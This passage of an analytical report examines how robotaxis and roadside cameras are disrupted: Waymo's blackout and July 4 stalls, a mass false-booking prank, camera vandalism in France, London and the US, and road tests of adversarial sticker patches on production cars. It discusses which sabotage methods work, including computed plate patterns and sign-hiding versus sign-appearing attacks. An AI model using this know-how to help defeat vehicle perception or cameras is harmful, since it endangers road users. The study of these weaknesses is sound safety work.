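The Phoenix closures were also planned, so a company that received the road authority's schedule could have marked the ramps as closed in its map before the crews arrived. Its cars would then not have had to rely on reading the signs. This would not work for emergency closures, or when a crew starts early or moves to a different ramp.

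Waymo stopped using freeways while it worked on the problem. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that at the end of July, the company was about to return to Bay Area freeways after updating its software to handle closures and construction better. The update did not prevent that autumn's freeway incidents or the recall that followed in November.

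Koopman had already criticized this pattern after the June recall, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. Koopman argues that with floods, school buses and construction zones, Waymo kept its cars running after a quick fix, and more incidents followed. Koopman thinks the company should have started an urgent investigation after the first Phoenix case on April 11, without waiting for five more. The November recall strengthens the criticism, because the summer's fix had taken weeks and included a pause in freeway service.

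Gilmer and colleagues claim that cars must handle missing signs anyway. That is a sound requirement for designers, but these failures are a reason to doubt that cars already meet it. They are least likely to meet it at a newly closed ramp, where the map may be out of date. Someone could exploit this by covering or removing the closure sign, and a computed patch would add little unless workers nearby were likely to notice that the sign was gone.

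## Many robotaxis stopped at once: blackout, fireworks and false bookings

A power cut can disrupt robotaxis at many junctions at once, whereas a missing stop sign affects only the cars that pass one. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights there went dark. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) described Waymos standing at junctions with their hazard lights on. The company suspended its service until the next day.

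The only time people deliberately stopped many robotaxis at once was in July 2025, when a group booked dozens of Waymos to one dead-end street as a prank. The blackout was not an attempt to stop robotaxis, and nobody planned the gridlock that trapped dozens of Waymos on July 4, 2026, in the city where the blackout happened.

### The blackout of December 2025

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the car sends remote assistance a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company set up these checks out of caution when its service was new, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

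The arrangement worked for several hours. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says it detected some dark signals as early as noon, but that requests for confirmation didn't rise far above the usual number until about 5 p.m. Waymo doesn't explain the timing there, but the sun set at about 5 p.m., so unlit signals may have become harder to recognize. As answers slowed, some cars remained stopped at junctions, and Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

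Waymo's filing reports 1,593 stalls of at least two minutes between noon and 11 p.m. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly counts these stalls as vehicles, referring to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and a hearing summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, makes the same mistake. Only 829 Waymos operated in the affected area during those hours, so they averaged nearly two stalls each.

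The total is also only a rough measure of the trouble the cars caused. It is meant to cover stops in which a car could not proceed without outside help, but Waymo says that some had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, and that it can't always tell whether the help was necessary. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. But Waymo has not published how long the stalls lasted, and the total counts a 40-minute stall the same as a two-minute one. Waymo told KQED that its crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two more.

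The city's own records suggest that first responders did more than that. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies at least four incidents in which they moved a stranded robotaxi. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many because staff had more urgent work than paperwork. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked a bus or other transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles lost 41 minutes. Three incidents affected the fire department:

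- At about 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:43 p.m., dispatchers asked Waymo to remove a car that was fully blocking Grant Avenue near a working fire. One of them was still on hold ten minutes later.

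The substation incident happened well before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't have caused it. The car may have stopped because of the fire scene itself.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

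### Why the stalls came together

Waymo's 70 or so remote agents can serve some 3,000 cars as long as the cars need help at different times. If each car needed an agent 1% of the time, independently of the others, an average of 30 cars would need help at once, with a standard deviation of about 5. Seventy agents would almost always be enough. But if a blackout made even 10% of 829 cars need help at the same moment, there would be 83 requests from one part of one city. Both percentages are guesses, but they show why a company with more than enough agents for an ordinary day can have too few when many requests have the same cause.

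The queue does have a limit, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. If $N$ cars all ask at once and each of $c$ agents takes $h$ minutes per answer, the last car waits about

$$W = \frac{N h}{c}.$$

If 70 agents answered requests from 829 cars at half a minute each, the longest wait would be about 6 minutes. It would reach 36 minutes only if each answer took three minutes. Waymo hasn't published how long its agents took that evening, but answers lasting a few seconds would not by themselves explain a 40-minute delay to an ambulance.

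Part of the explanation may be that the cars blocked each other. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis in images from that evening were stuck behind other robotaxis. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, said in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) that when the first car in a line can't handle a situation, "the rest turn into paperweights". A blocked car can't move even after an agent has answered it, so the order of the answers matters. Staff who handle each car separately may help the fifth car in a line before the first.

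Shared software makes it more likely that many robotaxis will stop at once. When the traffic lights at a junction are out, some human drivers hesitate and others push through, so traffic usually keeps moving, though not always safely. Waymo's cars all follow much the same rules, so a scene that stops one will probably stop others. Shared software also lets the company correct the whole fleet with one update.

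Since the blackout, Waymo has been able to mark a region as having lost power, which accounts for the dark signals and reduces the cars' requests for confirmation. A sudden rise in requests also sets off an internal alert. Reducing requests seems a better remedy than hiring alone, because a blackout can multiply demand faster than a company can call in staff. Cars do cross more dark junctions without a person checking, but if the 7,000 crossings went as well as Waymo says, the checks were probably preventing few mistakes.

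That remedy applies only to power cuts, though, and Waymo has said less about its general capacity. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that, at a prehearing conference in January, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled. The company disclosed the 1,593 stalls three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologized and said it had improved its staffing for large incidents, but would not say by how much. City departments also wanted their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software, but the company did not commit to that.

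Since July 1, 2026, California has required operators to let first responders reach a person on the hotline within 30 seconds. Later that month, Bay Area congressman Kevin Mullin announced a federal bill on hotlines and responder training, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

### The gridlock of July 4, 2026

Three days after the California deadline, more than 100,000 people came to northern San Francisco for fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic, many of them in the Presidio, a large park with few roads out. A photograph in KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) shows a parking area that more than 30 of them blocked for hours. Waymo declined to say how many cars had problems.

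The city, Uber and Waymo gave different accounts of the cause. Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that Waymos had struggled with the crowds even before the show and had stopped in travel lanes by its end, "ultimately bringing traffic to a standstill". *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Uber also blamed Waymo for obstructing a few key roads. As evidence, Uber said that at 9 p.m., 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were going 10 mph or slower, which it called twice as bad as during an air show the previous October. The figure doesn't show what slowed the traffic, and Uber competes with Waymo.

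Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and, in a statement to NBC News quoted by EVwire, unplanned road closures. Underscore SF objected in *SF's Fleet of Self-Driving Cars Prove Their Biggest Ops Are Fireworks* that the city had announced many of the closures weeks earlier. Both could be right if police closed more streets that night.

The crowd probably caused the gridlock, with the Waymos making it worse wherever they blocked one of the few exits. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos one part of a "stew of bad things". A long line of them stood on Edie Road, which connects to a main roundabout in the Presidio. But the transit agency admitted its system could not handle the number of people. A couple of miles away, one passenger's bus moved less than a block in 45 minutes among drivers who were breaking traffic rules.

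Many people in the area also reported losing mobile phone service that night. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman said that a car without a connection can't get remote assistance. Even with a connection, he said, a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at the same time. A car that loses its connection is supposed to pull over by itself, but on a packed road it may not have room to do so.

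Some Waymos ran out of charge while idling, and crews had to tow them. Most of these cars were probably already low and could not get back to a charger, since idling alone is unlikely to have emptied a full battery. If a stationary car used 3 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, two hours would take about 7% of a 90-kilowatt-hour battery. A remote agent cannot restart a car with a flat battery, and the tow truck has to get through the same traffic.

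Emergency workers may have had trouble moving the cars too. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes Lurie's letter, which cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed". The claim is secondhand, but it deserves investigation because the override is the last resort when remote help fails.

On the same night, other Waymos failed to stop when they should have. At least two drove over lit fireworks, and an empty one caught fire, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Simply making the cars less cautious would therefore be a poor response to the gridlock.

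Mandelman wants state rules that could keep Waymos off the streets during major events. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transportation technology, told ABC7 that this might work briefly but not permanently, since hospital staff and night cleaners still have to get to work and home. Lurie instead asked that companies prove their cars can handle such events before deploying them.

### Fifty bookings on a dead-end street

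In October 2025, Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, announced that in July he and about 50 other people had each ordered a Waymo at the same time. They sent the cars to what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street. Hoodline's *So-Called 'First Waymo DDoS' Attack Came from Same Tech Prankster* (2025) places the street near Coit Tower, while SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street In Prankster's DDOS Attack* (2025) guesses that it was in the Presidio.

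Walz called it the first "Waymo DDoS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a website with requests until it can't serve anyone else. The participants used the ordinary app and didn't break into Waymo's systems. *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (KFI AM 640, 2025) reports that, according to Walz's post on X, nobody got into the cars, so each participant presumably paid a no-show fee at most.

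The figure of 50 also comes from Walz, so it is weaker evidence than the numbers Waymo gave its regulator. Reports agree more on Waymo's response, which was to stop offering rides nearby. De Boer's *Hackers Block US Road With 50 Self-Driving Cars in Cyber Attack* says the closure covered a two-block radius, and Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026) says it lasted until the next morning. The prank's longest-lasting effect therefore came from Waymo's own precaution, which left legitimate customers nearby without rides overnight but also prevented a second wave of cars.

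Walz guessed that the jam wasn't much different from the end of a big concert, according to Futurism's *End of the Road*. This is a good reason for Waymo to limit how many cars it sends into a street with one exit, whoever books them. The limit would work against pranks without Waymo having to judge anyone's motives. Someone who repeatedly makes false bookings would also be easier to find than someone who puts a cone on a car, because each booking comes from a customer's account.

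### When stopping is not the safe choice

*When Stopping Fails*, by Tandon and colleagues, offers a broader explanation for such incidents, arguing that the minimal risk condition relies on the unstated assumption that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. That assumption holds on a quiet street but fails when the car stops in front of an ambulance.

The researchers draw on 11 entries from news reports, hearings and city documents between 2022 and 2026. In one 2023 entry, around ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In another, Waymos in Austin pulled over in bad weather, as designed, but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The researchers trace each failure to perception, planning or control, and propose that cars learn to follow gestures and spoken instructions from police and firefighters.

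The entries show that stopping can do harm, but not how often it does. Tandon and colleagues chose incidents in which something had gone wrong, and they acknowledge that the sample is small. A list like this leaves out stops that prevented a crash. A few entries describe the opposite problem, including cars that drove through emergency scenes and one that drove away from police.

Some of the paper's proposals would have helped more than others in the blackout. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that reliably understood them would not have needed a remote agent there. One gesture-recognition system cited in the paper was right almost 97% of the time, though only under controlled conditions. The paper also recommends more remote guidance, but that ran short during the blackout.

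The earlier toy calculation can include the harm a stopped car does to others. When the harm from a needless stop, $S$, was a thousandth of the harm from hitting someone, the threshold for stopping was about 0.1%. If the car would block the only way out for hundreds of people and an ambulance, $S$ might be a fiftieth of the harm from hitting someone, and the threshold would rise to about 2%. But a car can't set $S$ correctly from its own sensors, because $S$ depends on what is happening down the road and how many other cars have already stopped. The company is in a better position to supply that information.

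### What the accidents imply about sabotage

The blackout and the July 4 gridlock show how much harm a stopped fleet can do, but they are poor evidence that a saboteur could easily stop one. The causes were a power cut to a third of San Francisco and a crowd of 100,000. The blackout also left people stuck in elevators and raised the fire department's calls by 58%, so anyone able to cause one would do far more damage that way than by stopping robotaxis. Waymo's cars handled dark signals for about five hours before the backlog formed, so disabling a few traffic lights would probably cause only local delays.

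The prank is better evidence of what ordinary people can do on purpose, and its effect was modest, at about one car per person. By comparison, four cyclists with cones stopped three cars in one evening in 2023. Nobody has to approach a car to make a false booking, but the tactic needs many willing people with accounts.

Small acts of interference could do more harm when many of a fleet's cars already need help. During the Week of Cone, activists thought a crew could reach a car with a cone on its hood in as little as 10 minutes. On the night of the blackout, Waymo had more than 60 cars to retrieve, so a coned car would have had to wait for a crew to become free unless a passerby removed the cone.

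## Sabotage of speed cameras and number-plate readers

Roadside cameras had determined opponents long before robotaxis did. France introduced automatic speed cameras in November 2003, and vandals sprayed graffiti on 167 of their cabinets between June 2004 and May 2005, according to the government's reply to a parliamentary question, Le Fur's *radars*. Like robotaxis, these cameras observe the street automatically, and many of the people who attack them want to escape a fine or a daily charge. Such people would have had good reason to learn clever methods if those worked better than crude ones.

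### How a plate reader works

A plate reader photographs a passing car, often from behind. Many use an infrared lamp, because a plate's reflective surface sends the light straight back and stands out even at night. One model finds the plate in the picture, and a second reads the characters and gives a confidence score. The system then compares the number with a list, such as one of stolen cars or of vehicles whose owners have paid a charge. A speed camera also measures each car's speed, usually by radar, and photographs only those above the limit.

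Most sabotage stops the camera from recording the number plate. Paint, a sticker or a bag blocks its view, and cutting a power cable shuts it off. The make of the reader doesn't matter, because no software can recover characters that the camera never recorded. A speed camera that also has radar can't use it to read the plate.

*Rapport général* (de Montgolfier and Gabouty, 2019), a report to the French Senate, describes people putting a bag around a speed camera so that it could no longer recognize plates. The radar may well keep working through thin plastic, but the authorities can't fine a car they can't identify. For French plates, the share of the cameras' offense messages that led to a fine fell from 75.8% in 2017 to 66.5% in 2018. According to the report, the fall was due to several technical problems, which vandalism made worse.

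### France's speed cameras and the yellow vests

In July 2018, France lowered the speed limit on two-lane rural roads from 90 to 80 km/h. Light damage to speed cameras had been rising since the government announced the change, and mass destruction began with the yellow vest protests on November 17. By January 10, 2019, protesters had damaged 60% of the country's fixed speed cameras, the interior ministry told CNN (2019). They spray-painted the cameras, covered them in film or burned them.

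The 60% figure includes all damage, from graffiti to burned-out cameras. In Naegelen's *Sécurité routière*, a member of parliament put the share of damaged or destroyed cameras at 75%. The ministry replied that vandals had destroyed 25% between January 2018 and March 2019. Graffiti made up 83% of the damage, and crews cleaned each camera within three days. The ministry concluded that the great majority of cameras had kept working.

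According to de Montgolfier and Gabouty, the average availability of France's speed cameras fell to 88% in 2018 and 75% in 2019, against a target of 93% for 2020. Most of the lost time probably came from a small minority of the attacks. In its answer to Gouttefarde's *Dégradations des radars automatiques* (2018), the ministry counted 24,160 cases of light damage between January 2017 and January 2021, along with 1,948 heavily vandalized cameras and 1,663 destroyed ones. If each light attack disabled a camera for three days, the total would be about 72,000 camera-days. If each destroyed camera took a year to replace, which is a guess, the total would be about 607,000 camera-days, more than eight times as many.

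CNN reported that repair costs ranged from €500 for minor damage to €60,000–€80,000 for a complete replacement. The Connexion's *Driving fine bonanza as France increases number of speed cameras* puts the cost of vandalism at €33 million in 2018 and €36 million in 2019.

The state lost far more in fines, though the amount depends on the baseline. The Connexion's *France speed camera damage ‘cost €660m and death rise’* gives a shortfall of €209 million in 2018 and possibly €455 million in 2019, compared with what the government had expected to collect. The two-year loss was about €330 million, half that total, compared with the €824 million collected in 2017 and using the Senate report's estimate of €600 million for 2019. The lower speed limit would probably have increased fines if the cameras had kept working, so the true loss may lie between the two figures.

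The vandalism may also have cost lives. French Road Safety Observatory's *Provisional 12 months evaluation of the speed limit reduction* (2019) found that cars slowed by an average of 3.9 km/h after the limit changed, but sped up again by about 1 km/h after the attacks began in November. It estimated the number of lives the country failed to save in two ways:

- From July to October 2018, deaths on the rural network were about 30 a month below the average for earlier years. Over the next eight months, they were only 11 a month below it. If the early gain had lasted, about 150 more people would have survived.
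- The rise of 1 km/h canceled about a quarter of the original slowdown. The observatory assumed that this cost a seventh of the 70 lives gained from November to April, and a third of the 90 expected in May and June. The total is 40.

The estimate of 150 depends heavily on October, which had 61 fewer deaths than usual and accounted for about half of the early gain. Without October, the early gain would be 19 a month and the same method would give about 64 lives. The estimate of 40 is more credible because it relies on measured speeds, but drivers might have sped up somewhat anyway as they got used to the new limit. Even so, blinding a speed camera can plausibly get people killed, because some drivers go faster when nothing is checking their speed.

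France replaced the destroyed cameras with "turret" models mounted 2.6 meters above the ground. The ministry also planned to strengthen their poles, and police began filming the most frequently attacked sites, according to the ministry's answer to Cazenove in *La protection des radars fixes*. The Local's *Dozens of France's new 'invincible' speed cameras have already been vandalised* (2019) reports that vandals had damaged dozens of the new cameras by August 2019, and describes attacks on cameras with a shotgun and a blowtorch.

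By 2022, damage had fallen close to its 2016 level, the ministry said in its reply to Lelouis in *Sur l'ampleur de dégradation des radars* (2023). But repairing the damage from the peak, which lasted about five months, took two years, and longer for motorway cameras. In 2024, camera availability fell from 88% to 81%, partly because of renewed damage during farmers' demonstrations, according to The Connexion's *Drop in French radar fine income in 2024 after damage to cameras*.

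### London's emission-zone cameras

Drivers of more polluting vehicles pay £12.50 a day to use London's Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ), which the city extended to every borough on August 29, 2023. Saboteurs known as Blade Runners, who opposed the charge, had been attacking the zone's plate readers for months. Police figures reported by Guernsey Press (2023) shortly before the extension list 185 damaged cables, 164 stolen cameras and 38 obscured ones. A camera could be counted twice if somebody cut its cable and then stole it. By November, the police had counted 767 cases of damage and 220 thefts since April 1, according to ITV's *Nearly 1,000 Ulez cameras damaged or stolen in seven months* (2023).

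Campaigners counted many more attacks than the police. Their online map listed 4,536 between March 2023 and the spring of 2024, according to SW Londoner's *More than 4,500 ULEZ camera vandalisations since March 2023*. The most common method was to put a sticker over the lens. Eight cameras in Hillingdon had each been attacked 27 times. The campaigners have an interest in a high count, but the police figures cover a shorter period and may leave out stickers that crews removed without reporting a crime.

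Transport for London, which runs the zone, has refused to publish the cost of the damage, but said it was "significantly lower" than SW Londoner's estimate of up to £45 million. SW Londoner multiplied the number of attacks by £10,000, the supposed price of a camera, although removing a sticker costs far less than replacing a camera. Transport for London argued that almost all its spending on camera hardware since the extension was due to vandalism, so publishing the amount would help vandals measure their success. The data regulator, the ICO, accepted this argument in its *Decision notice* (2025), which also records that the attacks were continuing.

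Transport for London said it had enough cameras to run the scheme anyway, and some arithmetic suggests why. On April 27, 2024, the campaigners' map showed 636 of 3,455 cameras out of action, or 18%. Because the charge is daily, one successful reading is enough. If a driver passes three cameras in a day, and each is independently out of action with probability 0.18, the chance of escaping all three is

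$$0.18^3 \approx 0.6\%.$$

Losses were uneven, though. In Bromley, 57% of the cameras were out, so the same driver would have escaped detection on nearly one day in five, and more often by using the map. A speed camera usually checks its stretch of road alone, so no other camera catches the drivers it misses.

RAC's *Vandalism of ULEZ camera leads to ‘armoured’ response to vigilantes* reports that the authorities responded with steel cases to protect the wires. They also used vans carrying cameras. People vandalized the vans too, and more than 4,000 joined a Facebook group that encouraged members to report the vans' locations, according to ITV's *Ulez opponents start vandalising camera vans* (2023). Some campaigners also stood where crews needed to dig, so that the crews could not repair the cameras.

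By November 2023, the police had recorded nearly 1,000 offenses but arrested only five people. In the most dangerous attack, on December 6, 2023, Kevin Rees blew up a camera in southeast London with a homemade bomb, which threw debris more than 100 meters and damaged the window frame of a child's bedroom. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Man jailed for 15 years over ULEZ camera explosion* (2026). Somebody else had already cut the camera down that day, so the bomb put people in much more danger but did almost nothing more to stop the camera from reading plates.

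### Flock cameras in the United States

The American campaign is mostly about privacy. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells plate readers to police forces and businesses. It told Axios that it has over 120,000 cameras across the country (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). Police can search the records to find out where a car has been. Some officers have used the records to stalk former partners, and a Texas sheriff's office tracked a woman who may have had an abortion, according to Michigan Public's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), an NPR story.

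NPR's review of local news found vandalism of cameras in at least 36 states. People stole the cameras, sawed through their poles, drove cars into them, shot at them, and covered them in paint and stickers. In Oregon, vandals cut down six cameras and left a mocking note, Tech Newsday reported. Vandals spray-painted three cameras red in Edina, Minnesota, in August 2026, according to FOX 4's *Map*.

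There is no reliable national count of damaged cameras, and a tally of states with damage doesn't include the number of cameras damaged in each. Even 1,000 destroyed cameras would be less than 1% of Flock's network, so the physical damage has probably done little to the company's nationwide coverage, though it could matter in a small town with only a few cameras.

One of the simplest methods is to block the camera's view without damaging anything. A few times a week, Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, walks to a Flock camera near his house and holds a sign in front of it on the end of a roof rake, a long pole for clearing snow. The camera can't record passing cars while he stands there, and it works again as soon as he leaves. Such methods pose a legal difficulty. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of the French parliament asked for a clear penalty for masking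 a speed camera, because masking disables the device just as damage does. Denver's prosecutors faced a similar difficulty with the man who trapped Waymos without breaking anything.

Political decisions have removed far more cameras than these 1,000 hypothetical saws would. At least 100 cities have deactivated plate readers or canceled contracts with Flock or similar companies, according to DeFlock, a group that opposes the cameras. Florida revoked local police forces' permission to put plate readers on state highways, Good Morning America reported. Vandalism may have contributed to some of these decisions. Greenport, New York, decided not to renew its contract after vandalism and an intense public debate, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), but a police sergeant there said the cameras did not "fit operational needs". In La Mesa, California, vandals smashed cameras only after the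 council had voted to keep them.

### Altering the plate instead of the camera

A driver can also cover, dirty or alter the car's own plate. This protects only one driver, but it works at every camera on every trip, so it suits someone who wants to avoid paying. Disabling a camera protects every driver who passes it, so it suits someone who wants to end the scheme for everybody. If 10,000 cars a day pass a camera and paint blocks its lens for three days, the camera misses 30,000 passes, of which the vandal's own car may account for six.

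An altered plate can also go unnoticed for longer than a disabled camera. When a camera stops sending readings, its operator has an obvious reason to send a crew, but one unreadable plate is easy to miss among many. In France, about a quarter of the cameras' offense messages did not lead to a fine in 2017, before the worst of the vandalism. Unlike a camera vandal, though, the driver carries the evidence on their own car, where any police officer behind it may notice it.

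A computed pattern could in principle reduce that risk. The plate would look readable to an officer, but the software would fail to find it or would get a character wrong. The practical obstacles are considerable:

- The driver doesn't know the software in the readers along the road, so the pattern would have to work as a transfer attack.
- It would often have to work in infrared light, where two inks of very different colors can look the same.
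- If staff check the pictures that the software can't read, a pattern that leaves the characters legible gives the driver away. Mud over the characters defeats both the software and the staff.

Flock's cameras also record a car's make, model, color and alterations, which can still help identify a car whose plate is hidden. A convincing test of a computed pattern would involve driving the same car past several makes of working plate reader, by day and by night, with the pattern and then with a dirty plate for comparison.

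### What carries over to robotaxis

The camera campaigns are good evidence that people with a strong motive use whatever cheap tools are at hand. Thousands of attacks needed only a sticker, a spray can or a pair of cutters. When operators protected the cameras against one crude method, some attackers switched to a more violent one. Similarly, if a robotaxi's software ignored a cone on its hood, some people might stand in front of the car or break its windows instead.

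In other ways, robotaxis are harder to attack than roadside cameras. A roadside camera stands alone in a known place all night, while a robotaxi moves around, films the people near it and returns to a depot where staff can clean it. Such footage helped catch the man charged with slashing Waymos' tires in San Francisco. Moving around is only a partial defense, because opponents of London's mobile camera vans found them by sharing sightings, and anyone can find a robotaxi by ordering one.

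The biggest difference between attacking a speed camera and attacking a robotaxi is that a robotaxi can hit someone if it drives on with part of its view missing. A speed camera covered in paint stops collecting data, and the harm comes later and indirectly, through drivers who speed.

Plate readers can also cause harm by misreading plates. A California police department found in 2024 that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts it sent, according to Michigan Public. Most alerts can be wrong even when the cameras read nearly all plates correctly, because few plates belong to wanted cars. For example, if the cameras read 100,000 plates, correctly flagged ten wanted cars and mistook 24 other cars for wanted ones, 71% of the 34 alerts would be wrong, but these mistakes would affect only 0.024% of the plates.

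Such mistakes matter because the police may act on them. Cumberland, Rhode Island, ended its Flock contract after a lawsuit over a false arrest connected with the town's plate readers, according to the Institute for Justice. A driver who altered a plate to match another car's number could cause the same trouble for the other car's owner. An officer who receives an alert can read the plate again before stopping anyone, but a robotaxi that misses a stop sign reaches the junction within seconds and has no driver to catch the error.

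## Optimized stickers and lidar mirrors tested on real cars

In most published tests of adversarial patches on road signs, researchers print a pattern, photograph it and run the photographs through a publicly available detector, without using a car. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, describes a test of edge stickers on A4 prints of traffic signs against academic sign-recognition models. The few teams that have driven real cars past their patches got very different results.

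### Four cars on a parking roof

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published hiding attacks, which make a real sign go undetected, on four production cars. The cars dated from 2023 or 2024 and came from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars exactly, but disclosed that the four were among these five: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson.

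All four cars have a driver-assistance function that recognizes signs and shows them on a display. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limits, and one recognized both. This gave the researchers five combinations of car and sign, with either a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign.

Wang and colleagues chose three attacks, published in 2018, 2019 and 2022, because these were the only ones shown to hide physical signs from models other than the one used to compute the patch. None of the original teams had released its code, so they rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. On the original target models, one rebuilt attack did better than its paper had reported and the other two did about as well. They then computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, hoping the patches would also work on the cars. The three attacks, two detectors and five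 pairings made 30 combinations.

The researchers ran the tests on the roof of an empty parking structure on sunny afternoons. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, the structure's speed limit. They counted an attack as successful if the display failed to show the sign when a driver would have needed it. The displays were right every time with unaltered signs.

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models.

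| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack whose own paper reported by far the best score was the only one that never worked, even though its inventors had also reported fooling a production car. High transfer between academic models is evidently a poor guide to how an attack will work on a car.

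Three failed runs can't rule out a patch that works only some of the time. A patch that hid the sign on 60% of approaches would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. But if many of the 28 combinations had worked that often, at least a few of the 84 runs would have succeeded.

The average also understates what a persistent attacker could do. Both successes involved the same car's detection of stop signs. The researchers had made six stickered stop signs, and two fooled that car every time. Someone with access to the same model could have tried all six and kept the two that worked. This would be harder with a Waymo, because nobody can buy one to practice on and the company's cameras would be watching any test on the street.

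### Why hiding a sign is hard

The researchers think that one major reason for the failures is spatial memorization, in which a car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position. To discover this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. They then waited 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the empty spot.

Three of the four cars still acted on the missing sign. The stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed the spot, and the speed limit appeared as the car passed. Ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds. The fourth car no longer showed the stop sign after 20 seconds, the shortest wait tested.

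Memorization makes a hiding attack harder because a single detection anywhere on the approach defeats it. It helps an appearing attack because one false detection may be enough. Suppose that a car has $n$ separate moments at which it could detect and memorize a sign, and that the patch works at each moment with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{hiding succeeds}) = p^{n}, \qquad P(\text{appearing succeeds}) = 1-(1-p)^{n}.$$

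With ten such moments, a hiding patch that works 90% of the time succeeds on about 35% of approaches, while an appearing patch that works 10% of the time succeeds on about 65%. To succeed on half of all approaches, the hiding patch would have to work 93% of the time and the appearing patch just under 7%.

Wang and colleagues use a more general version, in which the patch's success varies with distance and the number of moments depends on speed:

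$$n = \frac{d}{v\,t}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, $v$ is the car's speed, and $t$ is the time it needs to memorize a sign. If $d$ is 30 meters and $t$ is one second, $n$ is about 13 at 5 mph but only about 2 at 30 mph. A hiding patch that works 90% of the time would then succeed on about 25% of approaches at 5 mph and 81% at 30 mph. The slow driving on the parking roof may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a street. If the cars can memorize a sign in much less than a second, which the experiment didn't test, hiding it would be harder at any speed.

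The assumption of independence also makes hiding the sign look harder than it is. The sticker and the light stay nearly the same throughout an approach, so a patch that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If the outcomes at different moments were perfectly correlated, the chance of hiding the sign would be $p$. The results from the roof fit strong correlation, because each combination worked in all three of its runs or in none.

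Even so, a patch that works well on average can fail at some distances. In outdoor tests against the model it was computed on, the 2022 attack hid a stop sign in 47.5% of frames overall, but in only 3.1% of those taken from 15 to 20 meters away. Taking memorization into account, the researchers estimated that it would succeed on 5.2% of approaches. When transferred to six other models, the three attacks succeeded on average in 39% of frames, but on only 13% of approaches with memorization included. The 2019 attack also has a version that makes a sign appear, whose estimated success after transfer was 64%, compared with 12% for the version that hides one.

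Memorization can't fully explain the failures on the roof. All six stickered stop signs failed against the car that didn't keep the stop sign in memory, while both successful attacks were on a car that keeps signs in memory for at least a minute. Many of the patches probably didn't transfer.

The study is indirect evidence about robotaxis because it measured what a display showed, not whether a car braked. No one appears to have published a test of an optimized patch on a robotaxi. The signs stood on the roof only temporarily, so no stored map could have included them. On a street, a robotaxi's map might have included the signs, and even the two successful patches might then have failed. But all three attacks are several years old, and newer methods may transfer better.

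### Signs that aren't there

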